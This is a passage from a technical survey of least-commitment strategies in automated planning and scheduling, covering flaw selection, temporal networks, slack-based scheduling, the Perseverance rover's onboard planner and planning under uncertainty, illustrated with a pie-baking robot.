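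For the choice of objects, the most direct comparison comes from Tsuneto, Erol and colleagues (1996), in *Commitment Strategies in Hierarchical Task Network Planning*. A hierarchical task network planner starts from a broad task, such as "make dessert", and replaces it with smaller tasks by following recipes that people have written for it. It therefore has to decide both which recipe to use and which objects to use, and it can settle either first. Tsuneto and colleagues tested three strategies:

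- The eager strategy chooses objects before it expands any more tasks.
- The reluctant strategy expands every task before it chooses any object.
- The dynamic strategy counts the options for each open task and each open object and takes the decision with the fewest. If there is a tie, it expands a task.

They tried these on three artificial domains. The table gives the average computing time per problem in seconds.

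| Domain | Problems | Eager | Reluctant | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the recipe determines the object | 100 | 2.88 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| B: the objects must match each other | 50 | 1.09 | 2.54 | 1.10 |
| C: a mixture of A and B | 100 | 2.15 | 1.83 | 1.38 |

In domain A, ten recipes each require a different type of object, and only one object has a known type. The eager strategy guesses an object before the choice of recipe has determined the type needed, so it created between 24 and 114 partial plans per problem, while the other two strategies always created 14. In domain B, the planner must find three objects of the same type among seven, then pass through two levels of tasks with four interchangeable recipes each. A reluctant planner can expand a hopeless case in 4 × 4 = 16 ways before checking the objects. The dynamic strategy matched the better of the two fixed strategies in A and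 B and beat both in C, where the best policy could change within a single problem.

Tsuneto and colleagues argued that deciding first where there are few options keeps the search tree narrow for longer. A tree of height *h* with three solutions has 3*h* + 1 nodes if it splits into three at the top, but only *h* + 3 if it splits at the bottom. At a height of ten, that is 31 nodes against 13. They noted that the argument isn't conclusive, since the size of a planner's tree also depends on how well the planner can prune bad plans. The domains were also made for the experiment, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence about practical problems.

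### Making the forced decisions first

The same idea applies to the order in which a partial-order planner repairs flaws. Gerevini and Schubert, in *Accelerating Partial-Order Planners* (1996), proposed that UCPOP should still start with threats that are certain to occur, then look for repairs that involve no guess. If no step can supply a condition, the planner can discard the plan at once. If only one repair is possible, the planner should make it, because every completion of the plan must include it. Otherwise the planner takes the newest unmet condition, as UCPOP already did.

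In the pie run, the first five repairs were all forced. For instance, only Bake produces a baked pie, and only Start can supply a clean bowl. If the pantry held both apples and cherries, the planner would have two possible repairs to choose between, and the rule would put that choice after any forced repairs.

Gerevini and Schubert also changed how UCPOP ranks unfinished plans. By default it preferred plans with few steps, few unmet conditions and few threats. They dropped threats from this count because a single later decision can remove many of them. The main speedups they report, from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, come from both changes together. The next table separates the effects of the two changes, measured by the number of plans UCPOP generated.

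| Problem | Default UCPOP | New ranking only | Forced repairs first only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi, three disks | 160,911 | 751 | 1,816 | 253 |
| Replacing a fridge compressor | 2,131 | 2,131 | 96 | 96 |
| Mounting a spare wheel | 3,396 | 351 | 357 | 574 |
| Inverting a tower of four blocks | 808 | 148 | 571 | 142 |
| Three-block puzzle | 44 | 36 | 67 | 41 |

On the fridge problem, the whole gain came from making forced repairs first. On the wheel problem, each change helped by itself, but the two together did worse than either alone. The three-block puzzle, which had been important in the case for least commitment, was too easy for the changes to matter. The largest gains came on harder problems. Default UCPOP took more than seven hours on a longer version of the wheel problem, in which the robot must also fetch its tools and inflate the tyre. The changed planner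 took 32.5 seconds.

Joslin and Pollack's rival rule, least-cost flaw repair, counts the possible repairs for every flaw, including threats, and repairs the flaw with the fewest first. On the longer wheel problem it generated 190,095 plans, against 5,885 for Gerevini and Schubert's rule. But in TileWorld, where a robot picks up tiles and drops them into holes on a grid, Gerevini and Schubert's rule did much worse than Joslin and Pollack's on the two hardest of six problems, and they had to revise it to catch up.

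The two rules seemed to support opposite conclusions about whether newest-first selection helps. Pollack, Joslin and Paolucci argued in *Flaw Selection Strategies for Partial-Order Planning* (1997) that much of the benefit Gerevini and Schubert had credited to newest-first selection came from other causes. As a default, they recommended repairing the flaw with the fewest possible repairs first, but postponing any threat that might disappear once the variables have values. They warned that this would work less well in some domains. *VHPOP* (2011), the online edition of an older paper on a planner of that name, gives the time spent counting repairs as the main disadvantage of least-cost repair, since a planner can generate far fewer plans and still take longer. A careful implementation reduces this overhead considerably.

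On this evidence, least commitment is a good default for ordering steps, but it isn't the best search strategy in general. A planner seems to do better by making the decision with the fewest alternatives first, which sometimes means choosing an object or a step early.

### Why forward search overtook it

Better flaw selection did not make partial-order planners fast enough for practical use. Pollack and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that these planners still could not match SIPE and O-Plan, which were built for practical applications. After about 2000, forward search from the initial state overtook partial-order planners in general-purpose planning, although researchers had largely dismissed it earlier. In 1995 Veloso and Stone had called it potentially "very impractical" because there are often too many reachable states.

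Two developments made it practical. One was a fast way to estimate the distance to the goal. The planner solves an easier problem in which actions never undo anything, and uses the number of actions in that plan as its estimate. In the first pie kitchen, the estimate is five actions at the start and four once the dough is ready. If the robot peels the apples first, the estimate becomes infinite, because no action clears the peelings off the counter even in the easier problem. The planner drops that branch immediately, without exploring plans that go on to mix dough and heat the oven. HSP, by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, and FF, by Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel, made estimates of this kind central to planning, and FF was among the strongest automatic planners in the international competition of 2000.

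A forward planner can also store the states it has visited, so that it doesn't search onward from the same state twice. Ten independent steps have 3,628,800 possible orders, but they lead to only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different states, one for each subset of the steps. Storing states therefore removes much of the repetition that partial orders were meant to avoid.

Both techniques need a complete state, which a partial-order plan doesn't provide. RePOP, which XuanLong Nguyen and Subbarao Kambhampati presented in 2001, worked around this by estimating how many actions it would take to achieve each unmet condition from the initial state. It also kept some threats as either-or constraints instead of making a separate plan for each repair. It was much faster than UCPOP, and it also beat Graphplan, a leading planner of the 1990s, on several problems where many actions can run in parallel. VHPOP combined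 similar estimates with the work on flaw selection and extended them to actions that take time. These planners recovered much of the lost speed, but their estimates mostly ignore how the steps already in the plan might interfere with what remains to be done.

Forward-chaining partial-order planners, such as POPF (2010) by Amanda Coles and colleagues, build the plan forward and keep a full state, but they order each new action only after the earlier actions it depends on or would interfere with. If the planner adds the oven step after the dough step, the finished plan still allows the robot to do them in either order. To keep a full state, though, these planners have to commit earlier to the order of steps that do interfere. Once such a planner has added the filling step, it can't put the crust step before it, so it has to backtrack and add the crust first.

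In 2025 and 2026, partial-order planning is probably a specialist method. It is still useful where actions take time and overlap, and where people supply recipes for breaking tasks down. Forward search remains the usual choice for ordinary classical problems, and the reasons that put it ahead still hold.

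## How schedulers leave start times and resource orders open

A scheduler starts with the steps already chosen and works out when each can happen. Shared equipment makes this difficult. Suppose the person has now asked for two pies, one apple and one cherry, and the oven holds one at a time. The robot knows what to bake, but it has to finish both pies before their deadlines.

The textbook form of this problem is the job shop, in which a factory must run several jobs on several machines. Each job has an earliest start time, a deadline and a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs one machine to itself for a known time. Finding a schedule that meets every deadline is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all cases. Most programs of the time searched by giving each operation a start time. Smith and Cheng (1993) belonged to a smaller group that searched for orders instead.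 For each pair of operations that need the same machine, their program decides only which goes first. This method is called precedence constraint posting, because the scheduler adds ("posts") ordering constraints one at a time until no two operations can overlap on a machine.

The result is a set of schedules, since the start times stay open within the limits the orders leave. According to the CMU Robotics Institute's *Partial Order Scheduling Procedures*, this keeps the program from discarding good alternatives during the search just because it had to pick a particular minute. It also lets people or robots choose each start time late, while the work is under way, and a small delay doesn't necessarily require a new schedule.

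### Times as a network of differences

To leave start times open, a scheduler needs a quick way to find out which times are still possible. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, supplied the one that schedulers still use. The variables are time points, such as the moment a pie goes into the oven. Each constraint limits the difference between two of them:

$$a \le X_j - X_i \le b$$

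If each pair of time points has at most one such interval, the problem is a simple temporal problem, and its points and constraints form a simple temporal network.

Each interval is two inequalities of the form *X_j* − *X_i* ≤ *c*. We can draw each inequality as an arrow from *i* to *j* with length *c*. If the pie must come out at most 50 minutes after it goes in, and cool for at most 30 minutes after that, then the cooling ends at most 80 minutes after the pie goes in. Limits therefore add up along a path of arrows, and the tightest limit between two points is the length of the shortest path from one to the other.

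One extra point, 0, stands for the start of the day. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the shortest distance from *i* to *j*, the latest possible time for point *i* is *d*(0, *i*) and the earliest is −*d*(*i*, 0). The network is consistent, meaning that some set of times satisfies all its constraints, if and only if no cycle of arrows has a negative total length. The inequalities around a negative cycle add up to a requirement that a time point come before itself.

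Floyd–Warshall, a standard algorithm, finds all the shortest distances in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of time points, so 100 points take about a million steps. Dechter and colleagues also proved that a program can then choose the times one by one, in any order, without revising any, as long as each new time respects the shortest distances to the times already chosen.

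### Two pies and one oven

Suppose the robot has these limits, in minutes after noon:

| Pie | Ready to bake | Baking time | Must be out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 50 | 120 |
| Cherry | 20 | 40 | 130 |

Taken separately, the apple pie can go in the oven at any time from 0 to 70 and the cherry pie at any time from 20 to 90. Some combinations of these times would put both pies in the oven at once, so the scheduler still has to keep their baking times from overlapping.

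Let *A* and *C* be the times when the apple and cherry pies go in. If the apple pie goes first, *C* must be at least 50 minutes after *A*, which adds an arrow of length −50 from *C* to *A*. The shortest path from 0 to *A* used to be the direct arrow, of length 70. The path through *C* is now shorter, at 90 − 50 = 40, so the apple pie must go in by minute 40. In the other direction, the shortest path from *C* to 0 falls from −20 to −50, so the cherry pie can't go in before minute 50. The same calculation for the other order gives the last row of this table:

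| Order posted | Apple pie goes in | Cherry pie goes in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 70 | 20 to 90 |
| Apple first | 0 to 40 | 50 to 90 |
| Cherry first | 60 to 70 | 20 to 30 |

The two ranges in each row depend on each other. With apple first, if the apple pie goes in at minute 40, the cherry pie must go in at minute 90. Once the robot has put the first pie in, it can propagate that time through the network to find the remaining start times for the second.

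The oven rule doesn't fit into a simple network because it requires either that *C* − *A* be at least 50 or that *A* − *C* be at least 40. Dechter and colleagues include a proof that such either-or constraints make the consistency question NP-hard, even with only two intervals for each pair. One way to solve the problem is to pick one interval from each constraint, test the resulting simple network, and backtrack if it contains a negative cycle. Ten dishes sharing one oven make 45 pairs and 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, combinations of choices. All but 3,628,800 of these are impossible because they order some dishes in a circle, but a search still needs good rules for which pair to settle next and in which direction.

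### The slack rule

Smith and Cheng base both choices on slack, the spare time that would remain if the scheduler put one operation before the other. If *est* is an operation's earliest start, *lft* its latest finish and *p* its duration, then

$$\text{slack}(i \to j) = \text{lft}_j - \text{est}_i - (p_i + p_j)$$

For the pies, the slack is 130 − 0 − 90 = 40 minutes with apple first and 120 − 20 − 90 = 10 minutes with cherry first, which are the widths of the ranges in the table. Slack is also the length of the cycle through point 0 that the new constraint would complete. With cherry first, the cycle goes from 0 to *A* (70), to *C* (−40) and back to 0 (−20), which adds up to 10. If the slack is negative, so is the cycle, and the scheduler can rule out that order without trying it.

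This gives the scheduler a rule for each undecided pair. If only one order, *i* before *j* or *j* before *i*, has a slack of zero or more, the scheduler must post that order. If neither does, no schedule can keep the decisions made so far. If both do, the pair is still open.

Delay can turn an open pair into a forced one. Suppose the cherries arrive late and the cherry pie isn't ready to bake until minute 35. The slack for cherry first becomes 120 − 35 − 90 = −5, so the apple pie has to go first. The same thing happens if both pies are ready and the robot leaves the oven empty. It can keep both orders open until minute 30. After that, only apple first meets both deadlines, and after minute 40 neither order does.

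When several pairs remain open, the scheduler picks the pair whose smaller slack is lowest and posts the order that leaves more slack. For example, the schedule might also include a quiche that is ready at minute 0, bakes for 20 minutes and must be out by minute 75.

| Pair | Slack one way | Slack the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Quiche and cherry | quiche first: 70 | cherry first: −5 |
| Quiche and apple | quiche first: 50 | apple first: 5 |
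| Apple and cherry | apple first: 40 | cherry first: 10 |

The scheduler first makes the forced decision, putting the quiche before the cherry pie. Of the two open pairs, quiche and apple has the lower minimum slack, 5 minutes against 10, so the scheduler orders that pair next. It puts the quiche first because that leaves 50 minutes of slack. The apple pie now can't go in before minute 20, which cuts the slack for apple before cherry from 40 minutes to 20. Cherry before apple still has 10, so the apple pie goes second and the cherry pie last. The whole schedule can slip by 20 minutes. The only other feasible orders are quiche, cherry, apple, which can slip by 10 minutes, and apple, quiche, cherry, which can slip by 5.

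The rule takes the tightest decision first because every new constraint can reduce the slack of the remaining pairs, so a conflict with five minutes to spare may have no solution by the time the scheduler gets to it. This resembles the most successful advice for partial-order planners, which was to make forced repairs first, then take the decision with the fewest options. The method keeps options open by the direction it chooses for each pair and by never fixing start times.

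Smith and Cheng tested the rule on 60 randomly generated problems, each with ten jobs, five machines and five operations per job. Their program never backtracked, so a problem counted as a failure if the program reached a dead end. It solved 56 problems, and all four failures were among the ten hardest, which had tight deadlines and two bottleneck machines. Three standard priority rules from factory practice, which choose the next job for a machine by a simple formula, each solved between 42 and 47. Two other schedulers, which are more elaborate and estimate the demand for each machine over time, solved all 60, although one needed an improved form of backtracking to do so.

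Those two schedulers took 78 and 128 seconds per problem on average, against 0.2 seconds for the slack rule. Part of the gap comes from the programming language, since the two schedulers were written in Lisp and Smith and Cheng's program in C, but the difference in language is unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred.

The smaller slack alone doesn't show how urgent a pair is. A pair with slacks of 3 and 20 is less urgent than one with 3 and 4, because one of its orders still leaves plenty of room. Smith and Cheng first used the larger slack to break ties, which brought the number of problems solved to 57. They then divided each slack by a root of the ratio of the smaller slack to the larger. With a square root, a pair with slacks of 3 and 20 scores 3 / √0.15, or about 7.7, so a pair with 5 and 5, which scores 5, goes first. The five versions of this formula they tried solved between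 58 and 60 of the 60 problems. They chose among these versions on the same problems, so the perfect result probably overstates how well the formula would do on new ones.

### When any allowed time will do

With "apple first" posted, every pair of start times that satisfies the network also keeps the two pies from overlapping, so the robot can pick times as it goes without checking the oven again. Policella, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *Generating Robust Schedules through Temporal Flexibility*, call this a partial-order schedule, a graph of activities and time constraints in which every solution of the time constraints also respects the resource limits. The network with no order posted is not a partial-order schedule, because it allows the apple pie to go in at 30 and the cherry pie at 40.

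Policella and colleagues worked on problems where a resource can serve several activities at once, which are harder than the job shop. Suppose an oven has four shelves, and a tart needs one, a pie two and a tray bake three. The tart fits alongside either of the others, but the pie and the tray bake conflict. A scheduler that sees that all three need six shelves and orders some pair of them may choose the tart and the pie, which leaves the conflict unresolved. To avoid this, it can look for minimal critical sets, which are groups of activities that exceed the capacity together but would fit if any one of them were removed. Here the only such set is the pie and the tray bake. Listing all these sets can take exponential time, so Policella and colleagues sampled them.

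They measured the flexibility of the finished schedule in three ways:

- The first measure counts the pairs of activities with no order between them, directly or through other activities. If the pie comes before the tray bake and the tart is free, two of the three pairs are unordered.
- Fluidity measures how far the gap between the end of one activity and the start of another can vary. It averages this over all ordered pairs and expresses the result as a percentage of the length of the whole schedule.
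- Disruptibility divides the slack of each activity by the number of activities that would move if it used all of that slack, and averages the results. Despite the name, a higher value is better.

The two-pie problem shows why one measure isn't enough. Neither order leaves any pair unordered, but the apple-first schedule is clearly safer. Taking the schedule length as 130 minutes, its fluidity is about 31%, against 8% for cherry first. For disruptibility, an apple pie that goes in 40 minutes late moves both pies, giving 40 / 2 = 20, while an equally late cherry pie moves only itself, giving 40. The average is 30, against 7.5 for cherry first.

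### Building the schedule loosely or loosening it afterwards

Policella and colleagues compared two ways of building a partial-order schedule. The first follows least commitment throughout. It keeps all start times open and computes, for each moment, the largest demand that any allowed choice of times could place on each resource. When that demand exceeds capacity, it orders two of the activities involved, repeating until no choice of times can cause a conflict. The calculation gives exact limits on demand, but it is slow because it solves a network-flow problem for each moment it checks.

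The second method first builds a single schedule. It starts every activity as early as possible and adds constraints only to remove the conflicts at those times, so only one set of start times is guaranteed to be safe. It then replaces the added constraints with chains. It treats each unit of a resource, such as each oven shelf, as a separate queue, assigns every activity to as many queues as it needs, and orders it after the previous activity in each. Since no shelf can now hold two things at once, any start times that respect the chains will work.

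They ran both methods on 270 problems of each size (10, 20 and 30 activities). The next table gives the results for 30 activities when conflicts are found by looking at simple pairs and by taking the larger of two samples of minimal critical sets. The last three rows show how much of the original problem's flexibility the schedule lost, so lower is better.

| | Least commitment, pairs | Solve then chain, pairs | Least commitment, critical sets | Solve then chain, critical sets |
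|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 43.3% | 96.3% | 82.2% | 97.0% |
| Average length of schedule | 118.2 | 79.2 | 116.1 | 78.6 |
| Computing time (seconds) | 24.8 | 5.4 | 68.2 | 9.5 |
| Constraints added | 63.3 | 35.1 | 59.6 | 34.0 |
| Unordered pairs lost | 76.8% | 75.0% | 83.6% | 75.3% |
| Fluidity lost | 30.8% | 40.8% | 44.3% | 39.6% |
| Disruptibility lost | 41.6% | 27.2% | 43.6% | 27.6% |

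Solving first and loosening afterwards did better on every measure in the table except fluidity, where least commitment with simple pairs lost less. It solved more problems in less time, and its schedules were about a third shorter and usually more flexible. Except for the first row, the figures cover only the problems that all the versions solved, which are at most 43% of the set and probably the easier ones. The comparison is therefore less informative about hard problems, though the least-commitment method often found no schedule for those.

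This is probably because the least-commitment method rules out every conflict that could arise under any allowed times, which means adding constraints against many that would never occur in a sensible schedule. Although it postpones choosing start times, it ends up with nearly twice as many ordering constraints as the method that chose them at once. Minton and colleagues similarly found that postponing more decisions could enlarge a planner's search. In scheduling, it also makes the result more rigid. Postponing choices during the search therefore doesn't reliably leave more choice to the robot that carries out the schedule.

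Policella, Cesta and colleagues (2007) reach the same conclusion in their longer account, *From Precedence Constraint Posting to Partial Order Schedules*, and call it somewhat surprising. The result also depends on how the loosening step is done. In the four-shelf oven, suppose the tart and the pie go in together and the tray bake, which needs three shelves, follows the pie. If the tray bake takes the tart's shelf, the chain makes it wait for the tart unnecessarily, so a late tart will delay it. If it takes the pie's two shelves and the empty one, it doesn't depend on the tart. In *Generating Robust Partial Order Schedules*, Policella, Oddi and colleagues (2004) searched among alternative chains, using two heuristics to guide these choices, and obtained more robust schedules.

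This assumes that the robot can choose start times freely and that baking takes as long as the recipe states. When durations vary beyond the scheduler's control, a consistent network no longer guarantees success.

### A scheduler on Mars

The Onboard Planner on NASA's Perseverance rover also leaves timing open, though in a different way. It entered primary operations on 5 October 2023 (Parjan and Gaines, 2024). Before that, operators on Earth gave the rover fixed start times and allowed generous durations because they couldn't predict how long activities would take. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the older Curiosity rover in which blocks of activity finished more than 20% early on average. The rover then sat awake, using energy, until the next fixed start.

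The Onboard Planner takes activities in order of priority, finds a time for each that satisfies its constraints, and checks that the rover can supply the necessary heat and energy. It does not backtrack, and once it has placed an activity, it never moves or deletes it in that run. Unlike a partial-order scheduler, it therefore commits early within each run, partly because the rover's computer has little spare capacity.

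The flexibility comes from running the scheduler again. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), the scheduler reruns when a new plan begins, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or finishes earlier or later than expected by more than a set margin, and at regular intervals. Between runs, a separate part of the software can start activities earlier than planned. While the scheduler computes a new schedule, the rover keeps following the old one for a fixed period called the commit window, which *Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and colleagues, 2018) describes. Engineers considered varying the window's length according to how long the scheduler was likely to take, but decided that the gain did not justify the extra software and testing.

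Motors and instruments need heating before use, and heating takes more energy when an activity has little leeway in its start time. If the start can shift by less than 15 minutes, the activity needs a helper activity that begins 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes sooner and runs its heaters for longer. A drive may also have a latest start time, like the apple pie's minute 40, and an earlier activity that overruns could push the drive past it. Operators can protect the drive by setting a cutoff for the earlier activity.

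By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans over 656 Martian days and gone through 10,688 scheduling cycles, or about 16 a day. The abstract of a later talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien 2026), gives totals of over 400 plans and over 700 days by December 2025. Operators can also mark activities as optional, to be done only if earlier savings leave enough time and energy. Over more than 300 days, the rover carried out 96% of these, which added about 7.7% to the activities it was directly told to do. Chien describes this analysis as informal. It comes from the laboratory that built the planner and does not compare the planner with the old method on the same days. It is good evidence that the system works reliably over long periods, but weaker evidence about how much extra science the flexibility brings.

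## Decisions that wait for information during execution

The Mars rover's scheduler runs again when an activity ends early, because nobody on Earth could have known how long the activity would take, even with more computing beforehand. The pie robot has the same problem if it doesn't know whether the bowl is clean, where the cherries are, or how long this oven takes to brown a crust. It needs either a plan that works in every case or a way to find out while it is acting.

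### Plans that cover every case and plans that branch

A conformant plan is a fixed list of steps that reaches the goal whichever possible state the world is in. A contingent plan includes steps that observe something, and its later steps depend on the result. If a robot doesn't know whether a bowl is clean, the conformant plan is to wash it anyway. The contingent plan is to inspect the bowl and wash it only if it is dirty.

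The better choice depends largely on how difficult it is to observe. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) gives the example of an instrument that may not be sterile. Checking is difficult and sterilizing is simple, so the sensible plan is to sterilize it without checking. When observing is easy and acting is difficult or dangerous, a contingent plan makes more sense.

Sometimes no conformant plan exists even though the robot could handle each case separately. In a standard puzzle, one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. A robot that doesn't know which package has the bomb can dunk both. But if every dunk clogs the toilet, the robot gets only one try and may pick the wrong package. Smith and Weld's planner detects such conflicts by building a separate graph of possible actions for each state the world might be in, then checking what an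 action chosen for one state would do in the others. With ten unknown yes-or-no facts, it would need 1,024 graphs.

A conformant planner assumes that the robot will observe nothing, but it can still leave the order of its steps open. *Engineering a Conformant Probabilistic Planner* (2011) describes one such planner, Probapop, which builds partial-order plans. Its designers chose partial orders partly because steps without a fixed order can run in parallel. Probapop was the only conformant planner in its track of the fourth international planning competition.

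Checking the results of earlier actions can be pointless even when it costs little. In *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, Pollock accepts that some decisions are best left until the agent carries out the plan, because they need knowledge it can't have earlier. He then describes a table with 300 blocks and a button for each. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and the agent earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. The agent has 300 pushes, and between pushes it can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

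The first push on any block succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53 on average. A block that survives a push must be greasy, so a second push on it is worth only $10 − $2 = $8. Since there are as many buttons as pushes, every second push would replace a first push on another block. The best plan is to push each button once and never look, because nothing the agent could see would change what it should do. With a single block and plenty of pushes, the best policy is to look after each push and try again if the block is still there.

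Pollock used the example to defend partial-order planning, since the 300 pushes have about 10⁶¹⁴ equally good orders and a partial-order planner doesn't have to compare them. But he argued that no existing partial-order planner handled contingencies adequately once probabilities and costs were involved.

### Durations that the robot does not control

The schedulers in the previous section could choose any start time that their network of time limits allowed. Vidal and Fargier (1997), in *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, pointed out that schedulers don't control some durations, such as how long a pie needs to brown. A consistent network is then not enough, because the scheduler must be able to satisfy the limits whatever those durations turn out to be. This ability is called controllability.

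Controllability comes in three strengths:

- Under strong controllability, one fixed set of start times works for all possible durations.
- Under dynamic controllability, the robot can always succeed by choosing each start time using only the durations it has already observed.
- Under weak controllability, a good set of start times exists for every combination of durations, but the robot may need to know the durations in advance to choose it.

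Strong controllability is the counterpart of a conformant plan, and dynamic controllability is closer to a contingent one.

Suppose the pie goes in the oven at minute 0 and takes between 40 and 60 minutes to brown. The robot can see when the pie is done but can't predict when that will be. The person also wants custard, which must be ready between 5 and 15 minutes after the pie comes out.

| Time to make the custard | When to start it if the pie takes 40 minutes | When to start it if the pie takes 60 minutes |
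|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | minute 35 to 45 | minute 55 to 65 |
| 20 minutes | minute 25 to 35 | minute 45 to 55 |

No fixed start time works in either row, because the two ranges don't overlap. But the robot can start a ten-minute custard when it takes the pie out. The custard is then ready ten minutes after the pie, so that problem is dynamically controllable.

With a twenty-minute custard, the robot has to start at least 5 minutes before the pie is done. It must start by minute 35 in case the pie takes 40 minutes, but it must not start before minute 45 in case the pie takes 60. The problem is weakly controllable, since starting 10 minutes before the pie is done would always work, but the robot doesn't know in advance when the pie will be done. An ordinary consistency check would miss this, because a pie done at minute 50 and a custard started at minute 40 satisfy every limit.

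Two changes would make the twenty-minute custard workable. If the oven always took between 40 and 50 minutes, starting the custard at minute 35 would work every time. Alternatively, the robot could get its information sooner from a probe that beeps 10 minutes before the pie is done. This would make the problem dynamically controllable, even though the baking time would be just as uncertain. So a robot can safely postpone a decision only if the information it is waiting for arrives before the decision is due.

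In *Dynamic Control of Plans with Temporal Uncertainty*, Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) showed that checking for dynamic controllability is, unexpectedly, tractable. The check looks hard because the robot's choices depend on what it observes, and there are many possible sequences of observations. They also showed how to carry out a network efficiently once it has been checked.

This result covers uncertainty about how long things take. In other problems, an observation determines which steps are necessary. For example, the robot may have to add a second layer of pastry if the first one cracks. *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (2012) combines both kinds of uncertainty in one definition. A strategy counts as dynamic if it gives a step the same start time in any two situations that the robot can't yet tell apart. Branching makes dynamic controllability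 much harder to check. *Dynamic Controllability of Conditional Simple Temporal Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2016) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete even without uncertain durations, which means it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder.

### Sensing, assuming and premature action

A contingent planner works out every branch before the robot moves. Alternatively, a planner can leave the rest of the plan blank, have the robot gather the missing information, and then resume planning. This avoids planning for cases that never arise, but the robot acts before the planner has checked how its actions fit with the rest of the plan.

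Krebsbach, Olawsky and Gini (1992), in *Sensing and Deferral in Planning*, measured this risk with a planner called BUMP. When BUMP needs a fact that it doesn't know, it can defer that part of the plan and add a step in which the robot uses a sensor. It can also assume a default value and carry on planning. BUMP has two strategies for deciding when to stop planning and start acting:

- Under Stop and Execute, BUMP hands control to the robot as soon as it reaches a goal that depends on a missing fact. The robot carries out the sensing step and everything that the plan puts before it, and then planning resumes.
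- Under Continue Elsewhere, BUMP sets that goal aside and plans the others. The robot starts only when every goal is either fully planned or waiting for a sensor.

In the test world, the robot had to bolt three open tool boxes shut. The three bolts were different sizes, each lay in a different box, and each needed a wrench of the matching size. The robot knew where the bolts and wrenches were, but it might not know a bolt's size until it used its sensor. If it bolted a box shut and then learned that the next bolt needed a wrench from inside that box, it had acted too early.

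Krebsbach and colleagues ran each strategy on all 1,296 variations of the problem. Each of the three wrenches could start in any box, which gave 27 arrangements. BUMP could take up the goals in six orders, and there were eight combinations of known and unknown bolt sizes. A run succeeded if the robot never had to undo anything.

The results for Stop and Execute were:

| Unknown bolt sizes | Average success | Success by order of goals | Average number of actions, if the robot may undo mistakes |
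|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% in any order | 20.5 |
| 1 | 75% | 100% if the unknown goal comes first, otherwise 63% | 23.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 63% if an unknown goal comes first, 37% if the known goal does | 27.2 |
| 3 | 37% | 37% in any order | 30.8 |

The success rate falls with the number of unknown bolts that BUMP deals with after the first bolt. It is 100% with none, 63% with one and 37% with two, regardless of how many sizes were unknown at the start. An unknown bolt does no harm if BUMP deals with it first, because the robot has not yet closed anything when it reads the sensor.

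Krebsbach and colleagues advise sensing as early as possible. The robot may have to act before it can use its sensor, and those actions might themselves be premature. In most of their cases, though, the benefit of planning the remaining steps with better information outweighed this drawback. Their rule is to work first on goals that involve unknown facts, which assumes that the planner can identify those goals. This was easy in the tool-box world because each goal had its own bolt.

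If the robot can undo its mistakes, the advice changes slightly. The most efficient orders put one unknown goal first and another last, with the known goals in between. The experimenters also tried a stricter rule, which requires the robot to read every sensor before closing any box. This prevents premature closings, but in the worst case the robot has to visit every box twice.

Continue Elsewhere, which makes the robot wait longer before it acts, was not always safer. It did better than Stop and Execute with one unknown size, usually worse with two, and much worse with three, where it succeeded in 22% of cases and Stop and Execute in 37%. A robot that closes the boxes in a fixed order and fetches each wrench only when it needs it also succeeds in 22% of cases, or 6 of the 27 arrangements.

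Krebsbach and colleagues explain why the effect of planning further ahead under Continue Elsewhere depends on the number of unknowns. With one unknown, it lets BUMP notice conflicts and reorder steps before the robot moves. With three, BUMP has to order steps without the facts that should determine the order, so its choices become arbitrary. Continue Elsewhere lets the robot commit to actions later but makes the planner commit to decisions earlier, and with enough unknowns the harm from those early decisions outweighed the benefit of acting later.

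### When a guess beats a perfect sensor

A default gives BUMP the missing fact at the start, when it is most useful, but Krebsbach and colleagues count the run as a failure if the default is wrong. To compare guessing with sensing, they multiplied together the reliabilities of all the defaults and sensor readings involved, then multiplied the result by BUMP's best success rate with the number of unknowns that remained. Those rates were 100% with no unknowns or one, 67% with two and 37% with three. The 67% came from Continue Elsewhere with a well-chosen order of goals, while Stop and Execute reached at most 63%.

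Suppose the sensor is perfect and all three bolt sizes are unknown. If the robot senses all three, it succeeds 37% of the time. If BUMP assumes a size for one bolt, with probability *r* of being right, and the robot senses the other two, it succeeds with probability 0.67*r*. The guess is better when

$$0.67\,r > 0.37, \quad \text{that is, when } r > 0.55$$

A default that is right 55% of the time is therefore as good as a sensor that is never wrong, because the robot may already have bolted the wrong box by the time the sensor's reading arrives.

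The same calculation applies to guessing a second size. After one default, a correct second default raises the best success rate from 67% to 100%, so it is worth using if it is right at least 67% of the time. A third default gains nothing when the sensor is perfect, because BUMP can already handle one unknown size without failing. If each default is right 70% of the time, the success rate is 37% when sensing everything, 47% with one default, 49% with two and 34% with three.

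A less accurate sensor lowers the thresholds at which guessing becomes attractive. If the sensor is right 80% of the time, the three thresholds fall to 0.44, 0.54 and 0.80.

These thresholds come from one artificial world, and they would change with the number of boxes and the way the wrenches are scattered. They also depend on counting every error as a complete failure. If the robot can detect a wrong guess, it can fall back on the sensor, and if that fails too, on a person. The expected cost of guessing first is then

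$$r\,C(D) + (1-r)\,s\,C(DS) + (1-r)(1-s)\,C(DSI)$$

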